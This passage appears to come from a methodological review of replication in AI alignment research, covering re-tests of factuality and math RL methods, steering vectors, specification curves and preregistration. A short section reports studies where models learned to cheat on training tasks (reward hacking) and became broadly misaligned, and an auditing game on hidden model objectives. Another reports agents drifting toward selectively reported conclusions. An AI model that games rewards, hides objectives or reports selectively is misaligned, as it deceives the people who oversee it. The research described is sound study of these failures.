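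FactGRPO also lost 18 points on TruthfulQA, and FAITH lost 25. The other three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model, but this doesn't prove they have no effect. If two models disagree on 12% of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, a paired test can reliably detect only gains of about 3.4 points or more, and Holm's correction raises that minimum.

Amatya and colleagues argue that FactGRPO's reward encourages padding, because it counts every supported claim, relevant or not. When they asked one version of the model about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, it said that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factuality part of the reward. The reward clearly has this weakness, but there is little sign that their short training run increased padding. The average number of supported but irrelevant claims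 fell from 1.4 to 1.1 in biographies and rose from 4.0 to 4.4 in answers to general questions.

### How fair was the comparison?

Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results depend on the training seed. They also used LoRA and smaller training budgets than the original teams. The last stage of training, which is the main invention in most of these papers, changed accuracy on the short questions by at most 0.7 points from the supervised stage before it. That could mean the methods add little, or the training was too light for them to work.

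FLAME was at a particular disadvantage in the shared comparison because it is supposed to train a model on that model's own answers, but the answers came from the older Llama 2 70B. Amatya and colleagues disclose this, along with many other differences between their versions and the originals. They couldn't avoid some of these differences, because FLAME's code was never public and the released settings for FAITH and KnowRL contradict the papers. They wrote to all five teams about such problems, but only the FAITH team had replied by the time they published.

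The comparison is therefore good evidence that these methods are unlikely to improve a small model much on a modest budget. It is weaker evidence that the originally reported gains were not real, especially for FactGRPO, which had little training.

### Reinforcement learning for mathematics

Many step-by-step reasoning models learned to reason through the same kind of reinforcement learning as KnowRL and FactGRPO, and mathematics problems have answers that anyone can check. Hochlehnert and colleagues showed how much scores on small mathematics benchmarks vary, and they also re-tested published models under one evaluation setup. They ran each model ten times on the smallest benchmarks, with settings suited to that model.

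The table shows the gains, in percentage points, of some of these models over the models they started from. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 questions in each year's test set.

| Trained model | Kind of training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | +7.6 | +4.7 |
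| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning on worked solutions | +18.2 | +18.7 |

The Open-RS team reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of its three models. Over ten runs, Open-RS2's gain on AIME 2024 has a standard error of about 2.9 points from answer sampling alone. DeepScaleR's gain, which has a standard error of about 2.6 points, was nearly as large on the newer questions. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning from the same small starting model, Hochlehnert and colleagues found only DeepScaleR to be robustly better across benchmarks.

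The result for STILL-3 is less clear. Hochlehnert and colleagues count it among the failures, although its gain on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors. That gain would be statistically significant in an uncorrected test, but not after correcting for all the models and benchmarks in the study.

Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the missing gains on AIME 2025 to overfitting, meaning that the methods suited the older benchmark better than new questions. Another explanation for Oat-Zero and LIMR is that the new questions were too hard. Their starting model got only 9% of them right, and both models improved by more than 12 points on a benchmark of 500 easier problems. But OpenThinker gained almost 19 points on AIME 2025, even though its starting model got only 7% right.

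All the supervised methods in the study consistently beat their starting models, but the results for one of them, OpenThinker2, show how selective reporting can hide a loss. OpenThinker2 scored much higher than OpenThinker on both AIME tests. On OlympiadBench, which its announcement hadn't mentioned, it scored 46.9%, compared with 55.6% for OpenThinker.

### Steering that works on average

A method can pass a re-test on average and still fail in many individual cases. Steering vectors are a good example. They change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. In the common version, researchers show the model $N$ questions, each with an answer $y^+$ that fits the desired behaviour and an answer $y^-$ that doesn't. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations:

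$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i,y_i^+)-a(x_i,y_i^-)\right]$$

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's personality and attitudes. They tried seven types of prompt for building the vectors, built each vector from 250 examples, and tested it on 500 other questions. On each question, they measured how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the desired answer.

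The average shift was in the right direction for all seven types of prompt, but steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis with fuller results, puts this share at 29% to 43%, depending on the prompt type. A small shift often leaves the model's final answer unchanged, so steering must have spoiled a smaller share of answers.

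On the six datasets where steering worked best, it had the wrong effect on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions. On the six worst, it had the wrong effect on around half, which is no better than adding a random vector might do. A paper that tested only the six best datasets would have made the method look far more reliable.

Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, so a team can check this before using a vector to predict whether it will fail. The study covered only one model, Llama 2 7B, and only multiple-choice questions.

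### Claims about how misalignment arises

Researchers have also re-tested findings about the causes of misalignment, which influence the choice of methods to prevent it. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also became misaligned in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a reproduction with openly available models and software. The models consistently learned to cheat, and some tests found severe misalignment, but the rate of misalignment was not consistently high across tests.

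Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code made it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* reports a failed attempt to reproduce this with a 32B coding model, which tended to produce code instead of harmful advice. The attempt used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the model to save memory, and this may have affected the result. Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in several models.

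Some developers make such checks easier. Anthropic built a model for an "auditing game", in which teams try to discover a model's hidden objective. It then released a similar open model, so outsiders can now try their own auditing methods.

### The results side by side

The table collects the main re-tests. It also includes Chen and colleagues' held-out test of the methods their AI agents found.

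| Claim | Re-test | Criterion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME makes biographies more accurate | Amatya and colleagues retrained it | Higher score than ordinary fine-tuning plus DPO | Held, at about half the size |
| FLAME doesn't reduce helpfulness | Amatya and colleagues retrained it | A judge prefers its answers about half the time | Failed (38%) |
| FactAlign makes long answers more accurate | Amatya and colleagues scored the released model | Significant paired gain | Held |
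| FactAlign makes long answers more accurate | Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without some of the data | Gain over the starting model | Failed |
| KnowRL raises accuracy on SimpleQA | Amatya and colleagues scored the released model | The published score returns | Held, but with fewer right answers |
| Open-RS improves mathematical reasoning | Hochlehnert and colleagues scored the released models | Significant gain over the starting model | Failed |
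| DeepScaleR improves mathematical reasoning | Hochlehnert and colleagues scored the released model | Significant gain, including on newer questions | Held |
| OpenThinker improves mathematical reasoning | Hochlehnert and colleagues scored the released model | Significant gain, including on newer questions | Held |
| Steering vectors shift behaviour as intended | Braun and colleagues built new vectors for 36 datasets | Average shift in the right direction | Held |
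| Steering vectors shift behaviour as intended | Braun and colleagues built new vectors for 36 datasets | Right direction on individual questions | Failed on about a third |
| AI-designed methods reduce ten alignment failures | Chen and colleagues tested them on benchmarks withheld from the search | Higher score than the untrained model | Held for all ten |
| Learning to cheat causes broad misalignment | *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* | High rates across several tests | Held in part |
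| Training on insecure code causes broad misalignment | *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* | Harmful advice on unrelated subjects | Failed, with altered training |

### Why there is no survival rate

The share of the thirteen rows marked "held" means very little. FLAME has two rows, one for each claim in its paper, and FactAlign has two because one team tested it in two ways. The table also mixes independent re-tests with a team's check of its own work.

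Researchers don't choose claims to re-test at random, so the survival rate among re-tested claims can differ from the share of all claims that are sound. Suppose a field has published 100 claims, of which 70 are sound. If researchers re-test half of the 30 unsound claims, because these look suspicious, but only a tenth of the sound ones, they will report 15 failures and seven successes. Only 32% of the re-tested claims survive, although 70% of all the claims are sound. The survival rate can instead be too high if researchers mostly re-test popular methods that many users already know to work.

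The number of methods whose gains survive reanalysis can depend on the criterion for success. When Amatya and colleagues tested each of the five factuality methods in its original setup, all five raised a main factuality score in at least one test, but none matched its published results in full. On the shared benchmarks, zero, one or two methods significantly beat the untrained model, depending on whether one counts FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain and FAITH's one-word answers.

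A re-test can also fail because the person running it made a mistake or because the instructions were incorrect. Four of Amatya and colleagues' first KnowRL runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions. Two of these runs used the released settings, whose learning rate is ten times the one in the paper. The other two skipped an initial stage of supervised training. With that stage and the paper's learning rate, the refusal rate stayed near 0.2%. If they had stopped after those four runs, they could have reported that KnowRL doesn't train properly.

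A successful reproduction can mislead too. KnowRL's SimpleQA score returned because the re-test used the same flawed measure as the original.

### How social scientists sampled claims

Social scientists have come much closer to measuring a real survival rate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They chose papers and claims at random rather than looking for doubtful ones. Reviewers checked the replication plans in advance, and the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

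Tyner and colleagues found a significant effect in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims they tried to replicate, or 55%. Some papers contributed several claims, and when each paper counts equally, the rate is 49%. Another 24 claims had a significant effect in the opposite direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was likely, because they replicated only positive results, which tend to be overestimates.

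Even this sample was not fully random. Teams completed replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers, and the selection depended on which teams were available and what skills and resources they had. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of those with completed replications.

The replication rate also depended heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions, which gave rates from 29% to 75% of papers. The definition with the highest rate pooled the original and new data, so it counted each original result as evidence for itself. The one with the lowest rate required the original effect to fall within the replication's confidence interval. Under that definition, a replication also fails if its effect is much larger than the original.

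The sampling procedure can be applied to alignment research, but these rates can't, because the field has different methods and different sources of error. A similar project would list all the papers that proposed an alignment method in a given period, choose some at random, and report the outcome for each, including those whose methods nobody could rebuild.

### Plans to replicate AI safety papers

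*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* describes plans for a team whose main work would be replicating AI safety papers. The team would reimplement each paper from its description, then check whether the claims pass a statistical test and whether they depend on a single model or a poor baseline. The team's founder expects most papers to replicate with at most two very minor problems.

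The team would choose papers by influence, how much other research depends on them, cost, recency and "vulnerability", meaning how unlikely they seem to replicate. Choosing by vulnerability makes sense for finding errors, but it would bias any survival rate the team published. The founder is aware of this danger and compares searching for bad papers to searching for haunted houses, since people sent to find them will return with a convincing story whether or not ghosts exist. To reduce selection bias, the team is considering a public vote on which papers to replicate.

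The idea drew offers of money and criticism on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One critic objected that the proposal was based on failed replications but didn't name any paper that had failed. Another participant warned against confusing misleading papers with sound ones whose methods work only with undocumented details. When a commenter on the later plan also asked for examples, the founder named a paper on adversarial training by Redwood Research, whose researchers had acknowledged that parts of their first account were misleading. The founder otherwise preferred not to criticize papers without a full replication.

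That restraint is fair to the researchers, but the critics are right that an unnamed failure is not evidence, because nobody can check it. Their objection is also a reason to fund replications, which would produce named results. Another commenter suggested that AI companies probably test important methods before adopting them. The founder doubted this and pointed out that outsiders wouldn't benefit from unpublished tests anyway.

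AI agents could make re-tests much cheaper. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to recreate figures from research papers. They built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has to recreate the figure within an hour, using a seventh of a high-end GPU. If the full experiment is too large, it has to design a faithful smaller version. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and on 60% of the tasks from other sciences, which it hadn't trained on.

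The scoring makes Faraday less suitable for finding false results. An AI judge graded each attempt partly on how closely the new figure matched the published one and how well it supported the paper's claim. The judge also graded the quality of the experiment and the agent's scientific integrity, but a careful experiment that contradicted the paper would still lose points. This scoring is reasonable for training an agent on famous results that are mostly correct, but an agent that checks new alignment papers should score as high for a sound negative result as for a positive one.

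## Can the evaluation setup reverse a safety ranking?

The fairest re-tests evaluate every method with the same prompt template, decoding settings, scoring rule and software. But another defensible choice of setup might change the ranking.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how often that happens to three small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B. They ran five alignment benchmarks and varied four parts of the setup:

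- The prompt was a bare question, a question with a role for the model to play, a detailed instruction, or a request to reason step by step.
- The prompt contained zero, three or five worked examples.
- The model either always chose its likeliest next word or sampled words at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7.
- The scoring rule either extracted a label from the model's written answer or compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers, without having it write anything.

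Probability scoring involves no sampling, so it works only with the first decoding setting. That leaves 48 setups for each of four benchmarks, 36 with written answers and 12 with probability scoring. The fifth benchmark allows only probability scoring, so it has 12 setups. With three models, this makes 612 scores.

The scores moved a long way. Qwen got anything from 14.0% to 69.3% on TruthfulQA, depending on the setup.

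### Counting reversals

A change of setup does no harm to a comparison if it moves both models equally. Li and colleagues therefore count how often the winner changes. For models A and B, let $N_+$ be the number of setups in which A scores higher, $N_-$ the number in which B does, and $|C|$ the number of setups. The flip rate is

$$\rho_{\text{flip}}=\frac{\min(N_+,N_-)}{|C|}$$

Six invented setups show how it works.

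| Setup | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 71 | 68 | 74 | 66 | 70 | 63 |
| Model B | 69 | 70 | 70 | 69 | 70 | 60 |

Model A wins three times, model B wins twice, and they tie once, so the flip rate is 2/6, or 33%. The rate is zero if the order never reverses, and it can't exceed 50%. It doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20.

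The next table gives the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models and how many of the six possible orderings of the models appeared.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Highest flip rate | Highest flip rate, written answers only | Orderings reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 47.9% | 36.1% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 25.0% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognizing implicit hate | 35.4% | 36.1% | 5 |
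| XSTest | Not refusing harmless requests | 29.2% | 36.1% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | | 3 |

For one pair of models on TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 setups gave the opposite ranking from the majority. On XSTest, an evaluator could have produced any ranking of the three models by choosing the setup.

### Is it the setup or just noise?

Closely matched models would produce numbers like these by chance. If the noise in each setup were independent, two equally good models would have an average flip rate of about 44% over 48 setups, and three equally good models would have a 99.9% chance of appearing in all six possible orders at least once.

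Every setup used the same 292 or 295 questions, so the noise in this experiment is not independent. The models were also not equally good on every benchmark. But on BBQ, their average scores across all setups were within 3.3 points of each other, so the high flip rate there may mostly mean that the models are hard to tell apart.

TruthfulQA offers much better evidence that the setup matters. With the bare question and no examples, Yi came first and Qwen last when the models wrote their answers, and each model beat the next by at least 15 points. When Li and colleagues compared probabilities instead, Mistral came first and Yi last. Both orderings held on three random subsamples of the questions. Each subsample contained 80% of the questions, so this check shows only about half the noise that fresh questions would, but a 15-point lead is too large for noise to explain.

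However, the two scoring rules measure different things. One checks whether a model writes a true answer, and the other checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false ones on a list. All 12 probability setups on TruthfulQA gave the same ordering, so a team that used only probability scoring would have concluded that the ranking was stable. A team that used written answers would often have gotten a different ranking.

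The XSTest result is weaker than it looks because one of the six orderings appeared only at a temperature of 0.7, which Li and colleagues included as a stress test. Some setups may also have measured nothing, since each model's lowest score on both XSTest and ToxiGen was exactly 50.5%, about what a model would get by giving every question the same answer.

On XSTest, larger models' scores varied less across four setups. The gap between the highest and lowest score was 34.6 points for the 7B Qwen model and 6.8 points for the 32B one. For Yi, it was 13.9 points for the 9B model and 2.0 points for the 34B one. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew with model size in both families, from 49.4 to 63.1 points for Qwen and from 21.7 to 27.5 points for Yi.

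Li and colleagues also compressed the models to fit on a consumer graphics card. When they remeasured 54 of the scores at higher precision, the median change was 1.7 points and the largest was 20.7, but the ordering stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons.

Bugs can change a score as much as any deliberate choice. An earlier version of their program cut the test question out of some long prompts. After they fixed this and seven other bugs, one score changed by 51 points.

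Comparing an alignment method with its baseline may be more reliable than comparing models from different companies. Both models usually start from the same weights, so a change of prompt may affect them similarly. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions and found that scores on the original wording overstate how well models do but still compare them reasonably well. But alignment training can change how a model writes its answers, and then the scoring rule may favour one of the models. In Xiaoyi Li's experiments, DPO seemed to help or harm a 3B model depending on the scoring rule.

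### One model, three software packages

The settings a paper describes may not be enough to determine the score. Li and colleagues tested the 7B Qwen model with three popular evaluation packages, using the same nominal settings and 300 questions per benchmark.

| Package | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 46.0% | not available |
| HELM | 61.7% | 91.0% |
| Inspect AI | 67.7% | 68.3% |

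Scores differ between packages by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Any difference in the questions drawn can't explain much of this, because the TruthfulQA gap is more than five standard errors. The packages also implement the same benchmark differently. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, while Inspect shows the model lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. HELM joins the text differently before ranking the options.

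This test used only one model, so it can't show that changing packages would reverse a ranking. But a 20-point difference between packages would be larger than almost any gain from an alignment method, so a team shouldn't copy a baseline's score from a paper that used other software.

### Running every defensible version

If several setups are defensible, a team can run them all. *Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed this for psychology and called it multiverse analysis. Its example was a pair of studies reporting that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and women with partners.

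The original researchers made five processing choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. Steegen et al. collected alternatives to these choices, many from the same researchers' other papers. After removing contradictory combinations, they had 120 ways to process the first study's data and 210 ways to process the second's.

The effect on religiosity was significant in 7 of the 120 versions of the first study, about as many as chance would produce, and in 88 of the 210 versions of the second. Most of the significant results in the second study disappeared when Steegen et al. counted women who chose one ambiguous survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", as having a partner. They recommend fixing such problems at the source, in this case by asking a clearer question.

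Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, turned the same idea into a procedure with a significance test:

1. List the choices and the reasonable options for each. Form every combination, and leave out those that are invalid or redundant.
2. Run all the specifications, sort the estimates by size and plot them as a curve. Below each estimate, mark the options that produced it.
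3. Repeat the whole analysis on many datasets with no real effect, and check how often they produce a curve as extreme as the real one.

Simonsohn and colleagues tried specification curve analysis on a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 gave an estimate in the predicted direction, but only 37 were significant. To create data in which the names had no effect, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, so the p-value for the curve is 0.85.

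A study of job applications found that employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names, and this result was much more robust. It was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, and shuffled data almost never produced that many significant specifications (p < 0.002).

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) brought the method to machine learning. They studied a system that predicts who has public health insurance, and varied both how it was designed and how it was evaluated. The same model could get very different fairness scores depending only on how it was evaluated. A developer could make a system look fair by choosing a favorable evaluation, a practice they call fairness hacking.

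### Ninety-six versions of the Forthright result

Suppose the Forthright team claims that variant B makes a model more honest than the baseline does, and that it finds these defensible options:

- four prompts
- two scoring rules, which either drop hedged answers or count them as failures
- three sets of honesty questions, with 500 questions each
- two LLM judges, which compare each written answer with the answer key
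- two versions of the baseline, one with default settings and one with a tuned learning rate

This makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 specifications, which require only three trained models (variant B and the two baselines). Each model answers 1,500 questions with each of four prompts, which makes 18,000 answers in total. Two judges judge every answer, which makes 36,000 verdicts. Changing the scoring rule requires only a recalculation, with no new answers.

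The published specification used the default baseline, dropped hedged answers, and produced a gain of 3.4 points. The table shows invented averages for each option, with the published option first.

| Choice | Average gain under each option (points) | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | default 2.20, tuned −0.30 | 2.50 |
| Scoring rule | drop hedged answers 1.45, count them as failures 0.45 | 1.00 |
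| Question set | 1.35, 0.95, 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Prompt | 1.05, 1.25, 0.85, 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Judge | 1.15, 0.75 | 0.40 |

If the effects of the choices are additive, the curve runs from −1.7 to 3.6 points, with a median of 0.95. Variant B is ahead in 65 of the 96 specifications. The published result is the second highest, which should make readers suspicious even if the team chose its setup in good faith. If every gain has a standard error of 1.55 points, only five are significant.

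The marks below the specification curve would show that variant B's gain depends much more on the baseline than on the judge or the prompt. All 48 specifications with the default baseline favour variant B, but only 17 of the 48 with the tuned baseline do. The team should therefore spend its remaining effort on tuning the baseline properly rather than testing a fifth prompt.

To test the whole curve, the team can shuffle the three models' names separately for each question, keeping each model's answers to that question together. It then recalculates all 96 gains, repeats the shuffle and recalculation at least 500 times, and counts how often the median gain is at least 0.95.

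This test accounts for noise from the questions but not from the training seed. To include the seed, the team has to shuffle the method names across whole training runs. With three runs of variant B and three of one baseline, there are only 20 ways to assign the names, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. With one run of each, there are only two ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.5 and the test isn't useful.

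### Which specifications belong on the list?

Critics of these methods worry that bad specifications will obscure the results of good ones. The Forthright curve has this problem, because a baseline with default settings is hard to defend when a tuned one is available. Removing the default baseline leaves 48 specifications, in which variant B loses by 0.3 points on average. A less careful team could have listed only the default baseline and reported that all 48 of its specifications favoured variant B.

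Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, summarize a dispute among political scientists over a much larger case. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in their field were not robust. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were poorly justified, for instance because they violated the assumptions of regression analysis. The estimates became more stable after most of those were removed. Bad specifications can therefore make a sound result look weak, as well as the reverse.

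A list can also mix specifications that answer different questions. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) requires all specifications to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise, the results may differ only because the specifications measure different things. The Forthright example therefore uses three sets of honesty questions instead of one set each for honesty, helpfulness and mathematics. By this standard, the highest flip rates on TruthfulQA and BBQ are too high, because they combine two scoring rules that measure different things.

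Choosing the list of analyses is also a researcher degree of freedom. Simonsohn and colleagues accept this and say that experts will reasonably draw up different lists. They argue that a biased choice of a whole family of analyses is harder to hide than a biased choice of one. A team can also preregister its list. Li and colleagues fixed their options and the rules for combining them before they saw the results, but they decided afterwards which pairs of models to highlight.

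The list should also keep specifications that fail to run. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports a reanalysis in which one fine-tuned language model failed completely in 36 cases. The paper separates the estimates on the curve by failure rate, so readers can see which ones came from unreliable methods. Switching between large language models also changed the estimates, and larger models did not do better, so a larger LLM judge is not necessarily better.

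### Why 65 out of 96 is not a vote

The 96 gains come from the same three models and largely the same answers, so they are not 96 independent pieces of evidence. In the study of job applications, all 90 specifications showed fewer callbacks for Black names. When Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names, all 90 specifications still agreed on a direction in about a quarter of the datasets, and the p-value based on direction alone was 0.125. The strong evidence came from the size of the effect and the number of significant results.

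Linde and colleagues warn against treating the most common estimate as the most likely to be true, which they call an "illusion of probability". The Forthright team could double the number of estimates near any value it liked by adding a few similar prompts.

Steegen et al. designed their method to show how a result depends on the choices behind it, and they set no threshold for calling a result robust. It seems better for alignment papers to use the method this way too. A reader learns far more from "Variant B wins only against an untuned baseline" than from "variant B wins in 68% of specifications".

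Large curves make such patterns hard to see. Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only 300 of their 1,728 hurricane estimates: the 50 highest, the 50 lowest and 200 chosen at random. Linde and colleagues propose a decision tree that keeps only the most important choices. For Forthright, the tree would probably split first on the baseline and then on the scoring rule.

### Letting AI agents explore the choices

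Writing thousands of specifications by hand takes a long time, and one team will overlook options that another would consider obvious. AI agents can now do much of this work. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents analyse survey data on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Their instructions described some agents as favouring immigration, some as opposing it and some as neutral.

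The agents produced over 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained after quality checks and a review by other agents. The estimates were both positive and negative, with 71% negative. The measure of immigration mattered most. Analyses based on the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative results, while those based on new arrivals tended to give positive ones.

Miao and colleagues also tracked how the bias developed. In their main experiment, each agent tried ten specifications in each of ten rounds and then picked one to report. The two sides began with nearly identical results, which diverged as the agents chose what to try next. Their final picks widened the gap further. The final gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views on the same question, although nobody had told the agents to reach a particular conclusion.

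A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the final reports passed an AI review, and most human experts approved 31 of 40 sampled reports.

To show when a reported result is unusual, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value. If a reported estimate is $t_0$ and $T$ is the estimate from a randomly chosen acceptable analysis, then

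$$m=2\min\{P(T\le t_0),\,P(T\ge t_0)\}$$

An m-value is like a p-value, except that it compares a result with those from other analyses of the same data, rather than from the same analysis of hypothetical new data. Two of Forthright's 96 specifications give a gain of at least 3.4 points, so the published result has an m-value of 2 × 2/96, or about 0.04.

When Miao and colleagues compared published human analyses of the immigration data with the agents' specifications, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05. Random picks from the same pool would be expected to give 5%. Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of selective reporting. Another explanation is that the agents' pool was too narrow, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods the agents hadn't tried.

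*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) gives a reason to take that explanation seriously. Gao and Xiao had 150 agents test six hypotheses on the same stock market data, and the agents explored fewer kinds of analysis than human teams had. A single choice could explain most of the disagreement. For trading volume, whether an agent counted dollars or shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the estimates.

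Gao and Xiao then built a system that addresses bad specifications more directly. One agent lists the possible choices in a published paper, and a second rejects invalid options before anyone has seen an estimate. A third runs the remaining specifications, and a fourth checks its work. They applied it to ten papers from a leading management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars per paper.

The main conclusions usually kept their direction but often lost statistical significance. Depending on the paper and the claim, they stayed significant in the original direction in 0% to 78% of the valid specifications. In three papers, the second agent rejected the original researchers' main choice as invalid. These percentages therefore depend heavily on the agent's judgement, which the original researchers might reasonably dispute.

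## What does preregistration add to a safety evaluation?

A specification curve shows how much a result depends on the choices behind it. In preregistration, researchers make those choices before any results can influence them. They deposit the plan in a public registry, which dates it and keeps the original version. The Forthright team could register a plan like this one.

| Choice | Registered rule |
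|---|---|
| Main claim | Variant B has a higher average score than the baseline on three named sets of honesty questions |
| Baseline | The standard method, tuned over as many learning rates as variant B |
| Training runs | Ten new seeds per method, all of them reported |
| Judge | One named model and version, with the exact prompt |
| Garbled verdicts | Count as failures |
| Main test | One t-test on the average scores of the training runs, at the 5% level |

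If thirty verdicts come back garbled, the team can still decide to drop them, but readers can see that it changed the rule. Writing the plan also makes the team think about statistical power while it can still change the design. With ten seeds per method and the seed noise assumed earlier, the team would probably detect a gain of 3.4 percentage points but often miss one of 2 points.

A single registered analysis would have kept the false positive rate in Simmons and colleagues' simulations at about 5% instead of 60.7%. Registration also gives readers a list of the planned tests that they can count, which corrections for multiple comparisons usually lack.

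### Preregistration and registered reports

A preregistration doesn't oblige anyone to publish the result. In the earlier example, where ten of 100 variants work, nearly half of the published claims would still be false if a different team preregistered each test but journals published only the successes.

A registered report addresses this by putting peer review before data collection. Reviewers assess the question and the plan, and if they accept them, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. In the example, readers would see all 100 results, including about 90 with no significant gain.

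Medicine used registration long before psychology did. According to Vaccaro, ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and has more than half a million entries, while the Open Science Framework, which many psychologists use, has more than 100,000 public registrations. Vaccaro cites Scheel and colleagues, among others, for early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern. But researchers who choose to preregister may also run larger studies or test less obvious ideas, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

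A detailed plan also helps people who want to repeat a study. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe an eight-year project in which researchers tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 cancer biology papers. None of the papers came with a protocol detailed enough for a replication, and the researchers managed to repeat only 50 of the experiments.

AI researchers have used these tools less. Hofman and colleagues adapted preregistration to predictive modelling in 2023, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe such initiatives as small, with few submissions, and note that AI research venues don't require preregistration. Some alignment studies are preregistered, including Yuan's test of whether a variant of DPO harms other abilities.

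### A preregistered test of six models

One of the largest preregistered safety evaluations, published in 2026, tested whether models become less safe inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up or repeats a model's work. Its author compared ordinary prompting with three scaffolds:

- ReAct has the model reason in a loop of several steps before it answers.
- The multi-agent scaffold has one copy of the model answer and a second copy criticize the answer, after which the first can revise it.
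- Map-reduce has the model split a question into smaller ones, answer them separately and combine the results.

Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered questions from four benchmarks covering truthfulness (TruthfulQA), social bias (BBQ), sycophancy, and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The analysis includes 60,112 scored answers.

The author registered four hypotheses: scaffolds change safety scores, the effect differs between models, it differs between benchmarks, and safety falls as scaffolds become more complex. The plan also set a margin of 2 points, within which a scaffold would count as equivalent to ordinary prompting. The table shows the main results, with Holm-corrected p-values. The last column leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, because the author had built most of the testing software with that model's help.

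| Scaffold | Change in safety score (points) | p | p without Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | 0.017 | 0.16 |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 | 0.017 | 0.086 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

The losses from ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are statistically significant with all six models, but both fall within the registered equivalence margin. Without that margin, researchers could have reported that all three scaffolds significantly reduce safety or dismissed these two losses as trivial.

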